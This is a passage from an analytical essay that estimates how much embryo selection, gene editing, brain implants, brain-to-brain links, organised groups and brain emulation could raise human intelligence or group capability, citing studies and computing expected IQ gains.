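*S* is the amount of selection, in SDs of the score, and the gain is in SDs of the trait. If the score's correlation with the trait is 0.35, someone 2 SD above average on the score will on average be only 0.7 SD above average in the trait, because the score doesn't capture most of the variation in the trait.

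Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites a score that explains more than 12 per cent of differences in IQ, which gives a correlation of about 0.35. Selecting for 10 SD on this score would give an expected gain of about 3.5 SD, or 52 IQ points. Benson-Tilsen rounds the correlation down to a third and gets 50.

The gain is so large because it depends on the square root of 12 per cent, which is about 35 per cent, and because the calculation assumes a score 10 SD above average. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall professional basketball player whose score for height was more than 4 SD above average. On a normal curve, the odds of reaching 10 SD are worse than one in 10<sup>23</sup>, so nobody gets there by chance.

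### The best of ten embryos

Clinics can already select embryos, but this falls far short of 10 SD. The embryos in one couple's IVF cycle are siblings, and siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population, so the SD of their scores is about 0.71 (the square root of a half) times the population's. The best of ten random draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 SD above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gives 1.54 × 0.71, or about 1.1 SD of selection.

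Several writers have estimated the gain from embryo selection. Karavani and colleagues used real genomes to simulate ten embryos for each of 500 couples, and scored them with the best data then available. A blog post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, assumes the best score that researchers could ever build from common genetic variants, based on a large study of siblings. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, on Gwern Branwen's website, also calculates an upper limit for common variants, but uses a higher estimate of how much they explain. The highest figure comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their results, they simulated 10 million couples and assumed a spread among siblings of 7.5 IQ points. Their gain of 11.5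 points is 1.54 times that spread, so they must have assumed that the score predicts all of it. A score that good would explain half of all differences in IQ.

| Estimate | Share of IQ differences explained | Published gain, best of ten | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | about 3 points | 3.4 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 14% | about 6 points | 6.1 points |
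| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% | 9 points | 9.4 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points | 11.5 points |

The last column shows the results of the formula above with 1.1 SD of selection, and they are close to every published figure. The estimates therefore differ mainly in how accurate they assume the scores are or could become, and very little in how they model selection.

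A typical IVF cycle yields five usable embryos, and at that number Karavani and colleagues' estimate falls to 2.5 IQ points. More embryos don't help much, since it would take about a thousand to double the gain from ten. Older mothers produce fewer embryos, and some that look healthy never lead to a birth. Parents who also want to avoid disease will sometimes have to pass over the embryo with the highest intelligence score.

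A particular couple may not get even the average gain. Karavani and colleagues give an optimistic example in which the score explains 15 per cent of differences in IQ, and the score and the parents' own IQs together capture all the genetic influence. A couple of average intelligence who chose the best of ten embryos would then expect a child with an IQ of about 106, with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of being below average. The researchers also tested scores for height in real families with about ten grown-up children each, and the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of them (Carmi Lab, *Questions and answers on our paper*).

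### How accurate the scores could become

Benson-Tilsen holds that genetic variation accounts for more than 70 per cent of the differences in IQ between people, which would leave a lot of room to improve polygenic scores. The sibling study behind the 14 per cent figure suggests much less room, at least for scores built from common variants.

Part of the difference is that a score can predict intelligence without identifying DNA that causes it. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so a score built from unrelated people partly reflects the kind of home a person probably grew up in. It also reflects ancestry. Neither helps a clinic choose between siblings, who have the same parents and ancestors. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that a recent score explained 4.9 per cent of IQ differences within families. Scores also work considerably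 worse for people of non-European descent.

The same post points to a stranger result from UK Biobank, a large British medical database. Young and colleagues (2022) found that the effects of genetic variants on a person's own cognitive ability were negatively correlated, at about −0.59, with the effects associated with the parents' copies. Taken literally, this would mean that variants associated with higher ability when a child carries them tend to be associated with lower ability in the child when the parents carry them. The post instead treats the result as a sign that something is distorting the data, which seems right. That is still worrying, because a clinic would base its choice on these measurements.

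Sibling evidence is the better guide for embryo selection because the embryos are siblings, so 6 points is a reasonable ceiling for choosing the best of ten embryos using common variants. That ceiling could rise, because today's scores leave out rare variants, which may account for some of the gap between 14 and 70 per cent.

Benson-Tilsen's estimate should also use the within-family figure, because an edited embryo gets new DNA but keeps the same parents and home. If the score explains 4.9 per cent of the variance instead of 12, the correlation falls to 0.22, and 10 SD of selection gives about 33 points instead of 50. This is only a rough correction, because the two percentages belong to different scores. Still, 33 points is five times the most that selecting among ten embryos could give.

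### Why changing DNA is harder than choosing it

A couple can't realistically produce enough embryos for selection to change a trait much. According to *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation (SD). Reaching 10 SD of selection would require repeated selection on cells in a laboratory, or editing, to assemble a genome that the parents would never have produced by chance.

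Editing has no built-in limit of this kind, since the changes add up and one embryo can be enough, but each change has a tiny effect. *Embryo editing*, also on Branwen's website, cites a 2015 study in which the variant with the largest effect added about 0.03 SD, or half an IQ point. A gain of 15 points would take 30 edits even if every edit added that much, and most variants add less.

Editors also need to know which variants cause higher intelligence. Neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so a variant can be a good marker for higher intelligence only because it sits beside a causal one. A clinic choosing embryos doesn't need to tell the two apart, because an embryo with the marker usually has the causal variant too. But editing only the marker would not raise intelligence, and might change some other trait by accident. Visscher and colleagues say that researchers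 know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty. For a trait measured on a scale, such as intelligence, the loss is proportional to the share of wrong edits, so if two in ten edits change the wrong variant, about a fifth of the expected gain is lost.

Both methods have side effects, which get worse as the change gets bigger. Carmi Lab notes that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a greater risk of anorexia and autism. The added risk is presumably small for a gain of 3 points but unknown for a gain of 50, because nobody has ever had that combination of variants. *Heritable polygenic editing* warns that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive.

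Benson-Tilsen addresses a general version of this worry, called Algernon's law. If evolution could easily have made a change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably reduces the number of surviving children, or at best makes no difference. He thinks the law has several exceptions. Natural selection is fairly weak, so harmful mutations build up faster than it can clear them, and an editor could remove more. Some changes may also have failed to spread only because they increased the brain's energy needs, which matters little when food is plentiful. These exceptions are sensible, but an editor can't use them to determine which of several hundred variants qualify.

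Editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. In the model Visscher and colleagues use, edited people would be substantially less healthy or fertile if such mistakes were both common (a chance of 20 per cent or more) and moderately harmful. Newer tools make fewer mistakes, and researchers have built versions that make dozens of separate edits. A change that is harmless in most people could interact badly with a rare genetic variant in a particular embryo, although studies of people and laboratory animals suggest that most genetic effects add up rather than interact.

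Benson-Tilsen expects the main bottleneck to be correcting the epigenome, the chemical marks that help determine which genes are active. Making hundreds of edits in a living embryo would be reckless, so he would start with stem cells in a dish, where a laboratory can edit cells, check them and discard any with errors. The finished cell would have the right DNA but the wrong marks, and an embryo develops properly only if the egg and sperm carry a particular pattern of them. Scientists don't fully understand this pattern and can't yet reliably restore it. One way around the problem would be to use whole chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already have the marks. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a closely related difficulty, making eggs and sperm from stem cells, as the chief obstacle to repeated selection in the laboratory.

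Benson-Tilsen thinks that if somebody solves this problem, one of his preferred methods could deliver more than 10 SD of selection for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. He labels the numbers in his overview's summary table as made up, and this estimate deserves the same caution.

### Editing the brains of adults

Editing adults would mean putting the same favourable variants into the brain cells of living people, who could decide for themselves. It would also avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen puts the ceiling at two or three SD, lower than he hopes for with embryos, because these genes have much of their effect before adulthood. Some act only while the brain is developing, and adults are past the periods when children learn most easily. The edits would also miss many cells, and the editing tools would damage DNA in some of the cells they reached.

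Two SD would still be 30 points, five times the most that selecting the best of ten embryos could give. But this is the least certain number in this area, because no one knows how to deliver hundreds of edits to billions of brain cells. British and American regulators have approved a first treatment based on CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, for sickle cell disease. It works on blood and relies on a single gene with a large effect. *Heritable polygenic editing* leaves open whether such treatments will ever work for traits that depend on many genes, particularly in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

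### Small shifts and very able people

A modest rise in a group's average can greatly increase the number of extremely able people in it. On a normal curve, about 32 people in a million are more than 4 SD above the mean, which on an IQ test means above 160. If the group's average rises by 1 SD and its spread stays the same, about 1,350 in a million score above 160, 43 times as many. A gain of 6 points multiplies the number by about five, and a gain of 3 points roughly doubles it.

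How much this matters depends on how many people take part. Suppose a country has 4 million births a year and 1 per cent of the parents use a method that adds a full SD to their children's IQ. About 54 of their 40,000 children would have an IQ above 160, compared with about 125 of all the other children. The parents who used the method would have a greatly disproportionate share of the children above 160, but still a minority. If the method added only the 6 points that embryo selection might offer, about six of their children would be above 160.

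The estimated gain of 50 points looks less superhuman when compared with people alive today. It would take an average child to an IQ of about 150, a level that roughly 3.5 million people already exceed, and those people don't run the world. Individuals this intelligent would be familiar, but a programme that produced them in large numbers for one country or company would be new, because no recruiter could hire so many.

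With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance, average parents would need about 20 SD of selection for their child to be expected to reach Benson-Tilsen's target of seven SD. With 10 SD of selection, about one child in 12,000 would reach it by luck. That figure assumes the normal curve holds that far out, which nobody can check.

The Swedish figures on chief executives and income give a rough idea of how much power such gains might bring. They fit a correlation of about 0.3 between cognitive ability and income. If that link were entirely causal, which is a generous assumption, 6 extra IQ points would move someone from the middle of the income range to about the 55th percentile, and 50 points would move them to about the 84th. Neither gain would bring one person close to dominance, although a large, well-organised group with the 50-point gain might matter much more than the average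 suggests.

### Clinics, laboratories and the law

Companies already sell polygenic screening of embryos, mostly for disease. Genomic Prediction offers risk scores for a panel of conditions, and Orchid screens for conditions including schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and cancer. A clinic that has read an embryo's DNA to screen for disease can also score it for intelligence at almost no extra cost. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review of the debate, reports that fertility clinics don't offer the screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready.

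Embryo selection is legal in the United States, according to Carmi Lab, but many other jurisdictions allow genetic tests on embryos only to prevent serious disease. Such a rule would not allow testing for intelligence, though a couple with the raw genetic data could perhaps get it analysed elsewhere.

Gene editing is much further from use than embryo selection. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. He went to prison, and scientists called for a moratorium. Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing, according to Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, which comes from a group that campaigns against such editing.

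The most prominent recent case for taking gene editing seriously is a paper by Visscher and colleagues, which *Nature* published in January 2025. Savulescu, who had warned with Persson that cleverer people could also be more destructive, is a co-author. Visscher and colleagues estimate that editing tens or hundreds of variants in an embryo might become technically possible in about 30 years. In their model, ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent, and five would lower "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

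Those figures do not carry over to intelligence. The effect on cholesterol is so large because a few rare variants protect strongly against high cholesterol and almost everyone lacks them. In the same model, depression, for which the known variants have smaller effects, fell only from 15 per cent to 9. For intelligence, ten edits worth half an IQ point each would add 5 points. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the edited variants are the causal ones, as the paper acknowledges. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply in the same issue of *Nature*, argues that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain even for disease, where the case for editing is strongest.

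Bans may not last if attitudes differ enough between countries. *Heritable polygenic editing* cites an international survey in which 64 per cent of Indian respondents favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than anywhere else. In an American survey of 6,800 people, only 17 per cent thought heritable editing was wrong. The paper suggests that some governments might permit it for fear of being outcompeted by others. A government acting on that fear would have to wait a long time for results.

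### Twenty years to an adult

Every germline method produces a baby, who then has to grow up. Someone selected as an embryo in 2026 will be about 20 in 2046, and may not do their best research until some years later. If editing on the scale Visscher and colleagues describe arrives on time, in the mid-2050s, the first edited adults will appear in the mid-2070s. A government crash programme could produce more of these children, but it could not make them grow up faster.

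The delay also slows down learning about the method. A laboratory can check an edited cell for mistakes within weeks, but it can't test an embryo's intelligence. Developers would have to wait years for the first useful test scores, and longer still to learn whether the children became unusually good scientists or had problems such as unusual anxiety as adults. Cautious developers would want some of those results before trying anything stronger. If developers didn't wait, they might create several cohorts of children before discovering a fault in the first.

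*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that a person's scores differ by an average of 8 points when they take an intelligence test twice, 30 days apart. That is more than the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos. Researchers could still detect the gain, because the noise averages out over thousands of children, but parents could not see it in their own child.

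Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect proxy but good enough for his purpose. He also wants creativity, wisdom, taste and the ability to solve philosophical problems, and a score built from IQ tests can raise these only as far as they correlate with IQ. They probably do rise with IQ to some extent within the ordinary range. Far above that range, IQ starts to lose its meaning because it is a rank among people. By his own figures, only about one person in a billion is six SD above average, so there is hardly anyone to calibrate a test on at that level. If a child were seven SD above average, nobody could tell from her IQ how much better she was at solving problems than the best people alive now.

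## How large an advantage linked brains and organised groups could give

People who linked their brains could already be trained adults, so any gain would begin as soon as the link worked, without a twenty-year wait for a new generation to grow up. The possible size of the gain depends on what the link connects. Most of today's implants connect one person to a computer, while a few experiments have connected brains to each other. Ordinary groups, from juries to armies, communicate by talking and writing. Researchers have tested more than a thousand ordinary groups, but the best-known experiment on linking several human brains involved fifteen people.

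### A person joined to a computer

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, thinks people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers can't keep up with their thoughts. In October 2026 he promised that output from Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, would be far faster than the fastest human speech or typing within a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

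Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, predict that Elon Musk's brain will communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone could handle. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements of how fast people take in information or act on it, counting only differences that matter to the task. For example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The typist therefore works at about 10 bits a second.

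Hand speed doesn't seem to be the main limit. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and a competitor studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded took in about 12. Some figures are higher, including 39 for speech in 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. That rate is still tiny compared with the billion or more bits a second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

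Neuralink's results so far fit the prediction. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that one participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits a second, up from the company's previous record of 10.39. Able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10, according to Neuralink figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). A Russian news report, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), describes another trial in which a participant produced 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent errors in the first week. By the typist's formula, that is about 6 bits a second. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an academic implant that was slower but more accurate, at 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong.

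These are large gains for people who can't move or speak, but they don't yet give an advantage to people who can. The Neuralink figures come from the company itself. It had 21 participants in January 2026, and no regulator had approved any of its devices by the end of October.

*Think Fast*, from the rival company Paradromics, reports a much higher rate of more than 200 bits a second, on a benchmark that Paradromics designed. But *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article by Angle on the company's website, discusses evidence that human perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits a second. If so, a person couldn't fill the channel with deliberate messages, although the spare capacity could make decoding more reliable.

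In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Boxuan Jiang (2026) explains why extra electrodes might bring diminishing returns. An implant in the brain's language areas could pick up words the user is about to say, is reading silently, or has decided to keep private. Somebody has to choose which of these count as the message, and choosing takes time. Jiang allows that people may form plans or meanings faster than their bodies can express them, but nobody has measured how fast.

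Even if Musk is right about bandwidth, sending thoughts faster might not improve them. A mathematician who spends a year finding a proof and an afternoon typing it would save only the afternoon. A computer could add more by doing some of the thinking. Neuralink has tested a function that lets a user think "Hey Neuralink" and hand a task to Grok, Musk's AI, which then operates the computer. But an able-bodied colleague can give the same instruction aloud. If a person with an implant and an AI outperformed everyone else, most of the advantage would come from the AI. The implant would matter only if it let the person use the AI in ways that speech could not.

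### One bit at a time between brains

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) connected people in five groups of three. Each group played 16 trials of a game like Tetris, in which one player, the Receiver, had to decide whether to rotate a falling block to fill a gap. Only the other two players, the Senders, could see the gap, but they couldn't move the block. All three sat in different rooms.

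A Sender stared at a light flashing 17 times a second to advise rotating the block, or at one flashing 15 times a second to advise leaving it. Electrodes on the Sender's scalp detected which rhythm was stronger, and a computer passed the advice to a magnetic coil at the back of the Receiver's head. The coil made the Receiver see a brief flash if the advice was to rotate, and otherwise gave a weaker pulse that produced no flash. The Receiver then chose the same way, by staring at a light. The Senders saw the result and could send new advice before the block landed.

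The groups made the right decision in 13 of 16 trials (81.25 per cent), compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though the computer falsified one Sender's advice in 10 of the trials. The Receivers gradually learned, from the flashes alone, to follow the other Sender.

Very little information passed between the brains. Each message was a single bit. A Sender had about ten seconds to answer, and safety required an eight-second gap between one Sender's message and the next, so the Receiver got at most two bits in about 18 seconds, or roughly 0.1 bits a second. This is a hundredth of the typist's rate. After allowing for errors, the reliable Sender conveyed about a third of a bit per decision and the unreliable one about a twentieth. A Sender could have conveyed more by speaking. The link also didn't make the group cleverer than its members, since either Sender could have solved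 the problem alone.

Experiments on animals have used implants, which can carry more information. The *BrainNet* paper describes three monkeys that jointly controlled a virtual arm, and rats with connected brains that unknowingly solved computing problems, including a forecast from airport weather data. Progress with people appears to have been slow. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces*, a technical survey from 2026, still used BrainNet as its example of linked brains.

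### How many connections a closer link would need

The two halves of a human brain are already linked by 200 to 250 million fibres, according to *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012). If each fibre carried about 10 bits a second, the rate Zheng and Meister give for a single neuron in the cortex, the bundle could carry 2 billion bits a second or more. The true figure is probably lower, since neighbouring fibres may send similar signals, but the bundle would still carry far more than speech.

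| Channel | Bits a second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BrainNet, both Senders together | at most about 0.1 (calculated) | Jiang and colleagues |
| Neuralink speech, one participant | about 6 (calculated) | *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* |
| Advanced typist | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Neuralink cursor record | 11.3 | Chip.pl |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Zheng and Meister |
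| Fibres between the halves of one brain | up to about 2 billion (calculated) | Sotala and Valpola, Zheng and Meister |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because it includes signals that a person never notices, whereas the typist's rate counts only deliberate choices. The two halves of a brain exchange signals without composing messages for each other, which is the main reason to think a brain-to-brain link that worked the same way might avoid the 10-bit limit.

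Benson-Tilsen estimated in 2024 that implants offered fewer than 10,000 connections, and that extra wiring between distant areas of one brain would probably need more than a million to have a major effect on problem-solving. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he suggests that two people might get some benefit from a link with about a hundred times fewer connections, or around 10,000. He thinks this alone makes such a link worth trying, but he isn't sure the pair would become much better at hard philosophical problems.

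His estimate of what implants offer still holds for the best-known device. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Two linked people might need about ten times as many, and reaching the higher figure of a million would take ten doublings. The implant also only reads from the brain, while a link between people has to write to it as well.

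Adding electrodes gets harder because they damage the brain. Benson-Tilsen says present ones kill more neurons than they record, which would be unacceptable with a million of them. Electrodes also miss the signals that neurons often send back to the cells that contact them, which may be important for learning. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* reports that Neuralink planned to begin high-volume production in 2026 and to push its threads through the brain's tough outer covering without removing it. This could bring implants to many more patients, but it wouldn't increase the number of connections in each brain. Merge Labs, a start-up that OpenAI helped to fund, hopes to avoid putting electrodes in brain tissue by using molecules and ultrasound to communicate with neurons. That might prevent the damage, but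 the work is at too early a stage to compare with electrode counts.

### Merging minds

Sotala and Valpola take the fibres between the two halves of the brain as their model for joining people. They say that when surgeons cut these fibres, the patient ends up with two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and preferences. They propose that if engineers instead connected two brains with enough artificial fibres, probably millions at least, the two minds might gradually become one that could draw on both sets of memories.

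A merged mind could notice things that its members would miss in conversation. Suppose a problem in economics resembled one in physics. Neither an economist nor a physicist could see the resemblance alone, and they wouldn't think to explain the problems to each other because neither would know that doing so was useful. Merging could also stop members from leaving the work to others, a common problem in large groups, because each member would want what the group wanted.

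But a direct connection would probably leave the pair with only one stream of attention, which Sotala and Valpola regard as a drawback. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a person can make choices at about 10 bits a second. Two separate people would therefore have about 20 bits a second between them, while a merged pair might have only 10. The pair would know more than either person did before, but they could no longer write two reports at once. For work that divides easily, they might do better to stay separate and talk to each other.

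Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to use an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that its owner would carry around:

1. Surgeons connect the device to a person's cortex, and it processes information by the same rules as the cortex does.
2. The brain and the device learn to interpret each other's signals, which would take at least days and more likely months or years.
3. The device then connects to other people's devices through a standard interface, which works like a shared language.
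4. The members draw on a common store of memories, while each keeps a separate stream of attention.

They think this could work because areas of the cortex seem to compete over what to represent, and each area's neighbours influence which interpretation wins. A device that joined in this competition might become part of the same mind. They also cite evidence that the cortex can learn to use unfamiliar input. When researchers rerouted signals from young animals' eyes to the brain area that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. Adults can learn to see, to a limited extent, with a device that turns images into touches on the tongue.

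This partly answers Bostrom's objection that every brain stores concepts in its own way, since a brain might learn another's format just as it learns to read a tongue display. However, those signals came from the outside world, where the learner could check them by moving or touching things. It is less clear how anyone could check an unfamiliar signal from a colleague's abstract concept, such as inflation. Benson-Tilsen's more basic doubt about adding computers to brains is that programmers don't know what the computer should do with the signals. He prefers brain-to-brain links because neurons can already organise themselves around other neurons.

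Sotala and Valpola's third method is to upload both people first. Connecting a neuron in Albert's emulated brain to one in Bob's might then be no harder than connecting two of Albert's own, and it would involve no surgery or dying cells. Sotala and Valpola expected physical exocortices to arrive before uploads. If uploads come first, the most powerful linked groups could be made up of emulations, which would also have the advantages of software. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a mailing-list post from 2009, argues that competition would push uploads towards this kind of sharing because societies that process information faster would win.

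People may also have good reasons to refuse to merge. Two communists might merge to promote their cause, then study it more deeply and find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. A minister who joined a group would bring state secrets into it, and an enemy might offer a deliberately flawed mind as a recruit. Groups whose members already agree and trust one another could merge most safely, but they also have the least trouble working together without implants.

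### How clever a talking group can be

Psychologists have tried to measure the intelligence of groups the way they measure that of individuals. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues studied 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and in the first of the two studies a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores.

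This group factor correlated only weakly, at about 0.15, with the average intelligence of the members. It was more closely related to how well members read emotions and how evenly they shared the talking. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher at reading emotions. If these results are right, an organiser could raise a group's intelligence considerably without recruiting cleverer people.

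Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found almost the opposite in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, the members' individual IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in intelligence between groups. They found no support for the idea that having more women or sharing turns made groups more intelligent.

Christoph Riedl and colleagues then combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They again found a general factor, and it predicted how well groups did on tasks outside the original tests. How the members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it wasn't an independent check, but it used far more data than Bates and Gupta had, and its results make the general factor fairly credible. It is less clear how much the members' own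 ability matters, which may depend on the tasks and on how much the members of a study differ in IQ.

The dispute affects how a government should try to build a brilliant group. If Bates and Gupta are right, it should look for brilliant members, and gene editing might eventually supply more of them. If Riedl and colleagues are right, it should first improve how people work together, and a brain link that helped members follow each other's reasoning or notice confusion might be useful even at a low data rate. But the studies mostly compare small groups with one another. The highest-scoring team could still do no better than its best member would alone, so the group factor doesn't show how large a group's advantage over individuals could become.

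### The cost of adding members

A group of *n* people contains this many pairs:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A group of ten members has 45 pairs, and a group of 100 has 4,950. Making the group ten times larger multiplies the number of possible one-to-one conversations by 110.

Suppose every pair of members needs 15 minutes a week to keep up with each other's work. In the group of ten, each member has nine colleagues and spends two and a quarter hours a week talking to them. In the group of 100, each member has 99 colleagues and spends almost 25 hours, more than half of an ordinary working week. With 200 members, each would need almost 50 hours, which is more than the whole working week.

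Organisations avoid this by preventing most of the conversations. If everyone except the person at the top reports to one manager, a group of 100 needs only 99 regular links. But news may then pass through several managers before it reaches the person who could use it, and each may shorten it or leave out something awkward. The economist and the physicist, in different departments, might never meet. Teams of AI copies also have to spend effort on coordination, as the experiments on language-model teams showed.

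Brain links might make a larger difference to communication within a group than to any single member's intelligence. If they made each conversation ten times faster, members of the group of 100 would spend only about two and a half hours a week in conversation. But people would also have to take in information ten times faster, and Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests that they couldn't. A shared memory would be more useful, because members could look things up when they needed them, as they already do with shared documents.

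### Firms and states as collective minds

Large organisations are already superhuman at many things, compared with a single person. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and built an atomic bomb in around three years, which no individual could have done in a lifetime. But large groups don't outperform individuals at everything. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Today's firms and states also don't count as collective superintelligences in Bostrom's sense, because a group would have to vastly outperform all of them across many fields to qualify.

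An organised group of ordinary people can gain enormous power over others. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading venture and came to rule much of India with its own army. Its directors were not known for exceptional intelligence. They had investors, a legal monopoly, good credit and local allies, and the company kept going when individual officers died or went home. This supports the idea that a group's power doesn't depend on unusual brains, but it is weak evidence about intelligence, because we can't separate the effect of the company's problem-solving ability from that of its money and soldiers.

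Some very capable organisations have gained little from their ability. In the 1970s, researchers at Xerox developed much of the modern personal computer, including a mouse and a screen with windows, but other companies made most of the money from it. Other organisations became powerful and then lost to a state. The American Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and the British government took over the East India Company's rule in India in 1858. Parliament had power over the company because it made the law under which the company existed, even though the company could probably run a trading post better.

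A lead in organisation is also easier to copy than a lead in individual intelligence. After 1868, Japan's new government adopted Western methods of schooling, banking, manufacturing and military command, and in 1905 it defeated Russia, one of the great powers, without any change in its people's genes. A country that fell behind a rival with linked scientists might catch up faster than Japan did by buying the same implants, unless the rival controlled the factories or kept the method of joining brains secret.

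## How large an advantage brain emulations and AI could give

A country could catch up with a rival's brain-linked scientists by buying the same implants, but catching up with its digital minds would mainly require buying computer chips. The size of the lead then depends on how many chips each mind needs and how fast it thinks. Emulations and AI are both software, but they differ greatly in both respects.

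### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail, so it does what the original would do for the same reasons. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either recall the event or say it had no memory of it.

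*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also sets a minimum standard for brain emulations. Its later web version requires a model to cover about 95 per cent of a brain's neurons, up from 90 per cent in the original. The model must connect them according to an accurate map of the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. It must also distinguish types of cell and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. It doesn't have to learn, so an emulated lawyer who only just met the standard might give a client good advice but not remember the client later that day. An employer would therefore need much more than the minimum.

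### From worms to mice

Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of any animal. This is roughly how far researchers have got:

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the wiring | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | complete, for several worms | 136 neurons with a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | forecasts of recorded activity, and separate circuits |
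| Fruit fly | 140,000, or about 166,000 with the nerve cord | complete | 166,700 neurons, run on a single chip |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre | nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre | 86 billion very simple neurons, at 1/120 of real speed |

The worm is the most discouraging case. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work, and the best model still does nothing but wriggle towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. One reason is that a wiring diagram leaves a lot out. When researchers activated the worm's neurons and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs, signals often took routes that the diagram didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The wiring also varies between worms, and 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two of the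 same age.

Results for the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of 127,400 neurons from the fly's wiring diagram. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, using what biologists already knew about feeding. The model made 164 predictions about experiments, mostly on feeding and grooming, and 91 per cent were correct. For those behaviours, at least, the wiring seems to contain most of what a model needs. But the model's neurons do not fire until something stimulates them, and it leaves out the slower chemical signals that change an animal's state. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) accepts it as a genuine whole-brain model but calls its neurons highly simplified.

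Fly research has moved quickly since then. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male's brain and central nervous system. The map has more than 300 million connections, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that uses a fly's wiring to move a simulated body. Some of that controller's skill may come from training. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) makes a more interesting claim, because without training the behaviour has to come from the wiring and the modellers' assumptions. None of this amounts to an uploaded fly, and *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026)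 cites a *Verge* article whose headline begins "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

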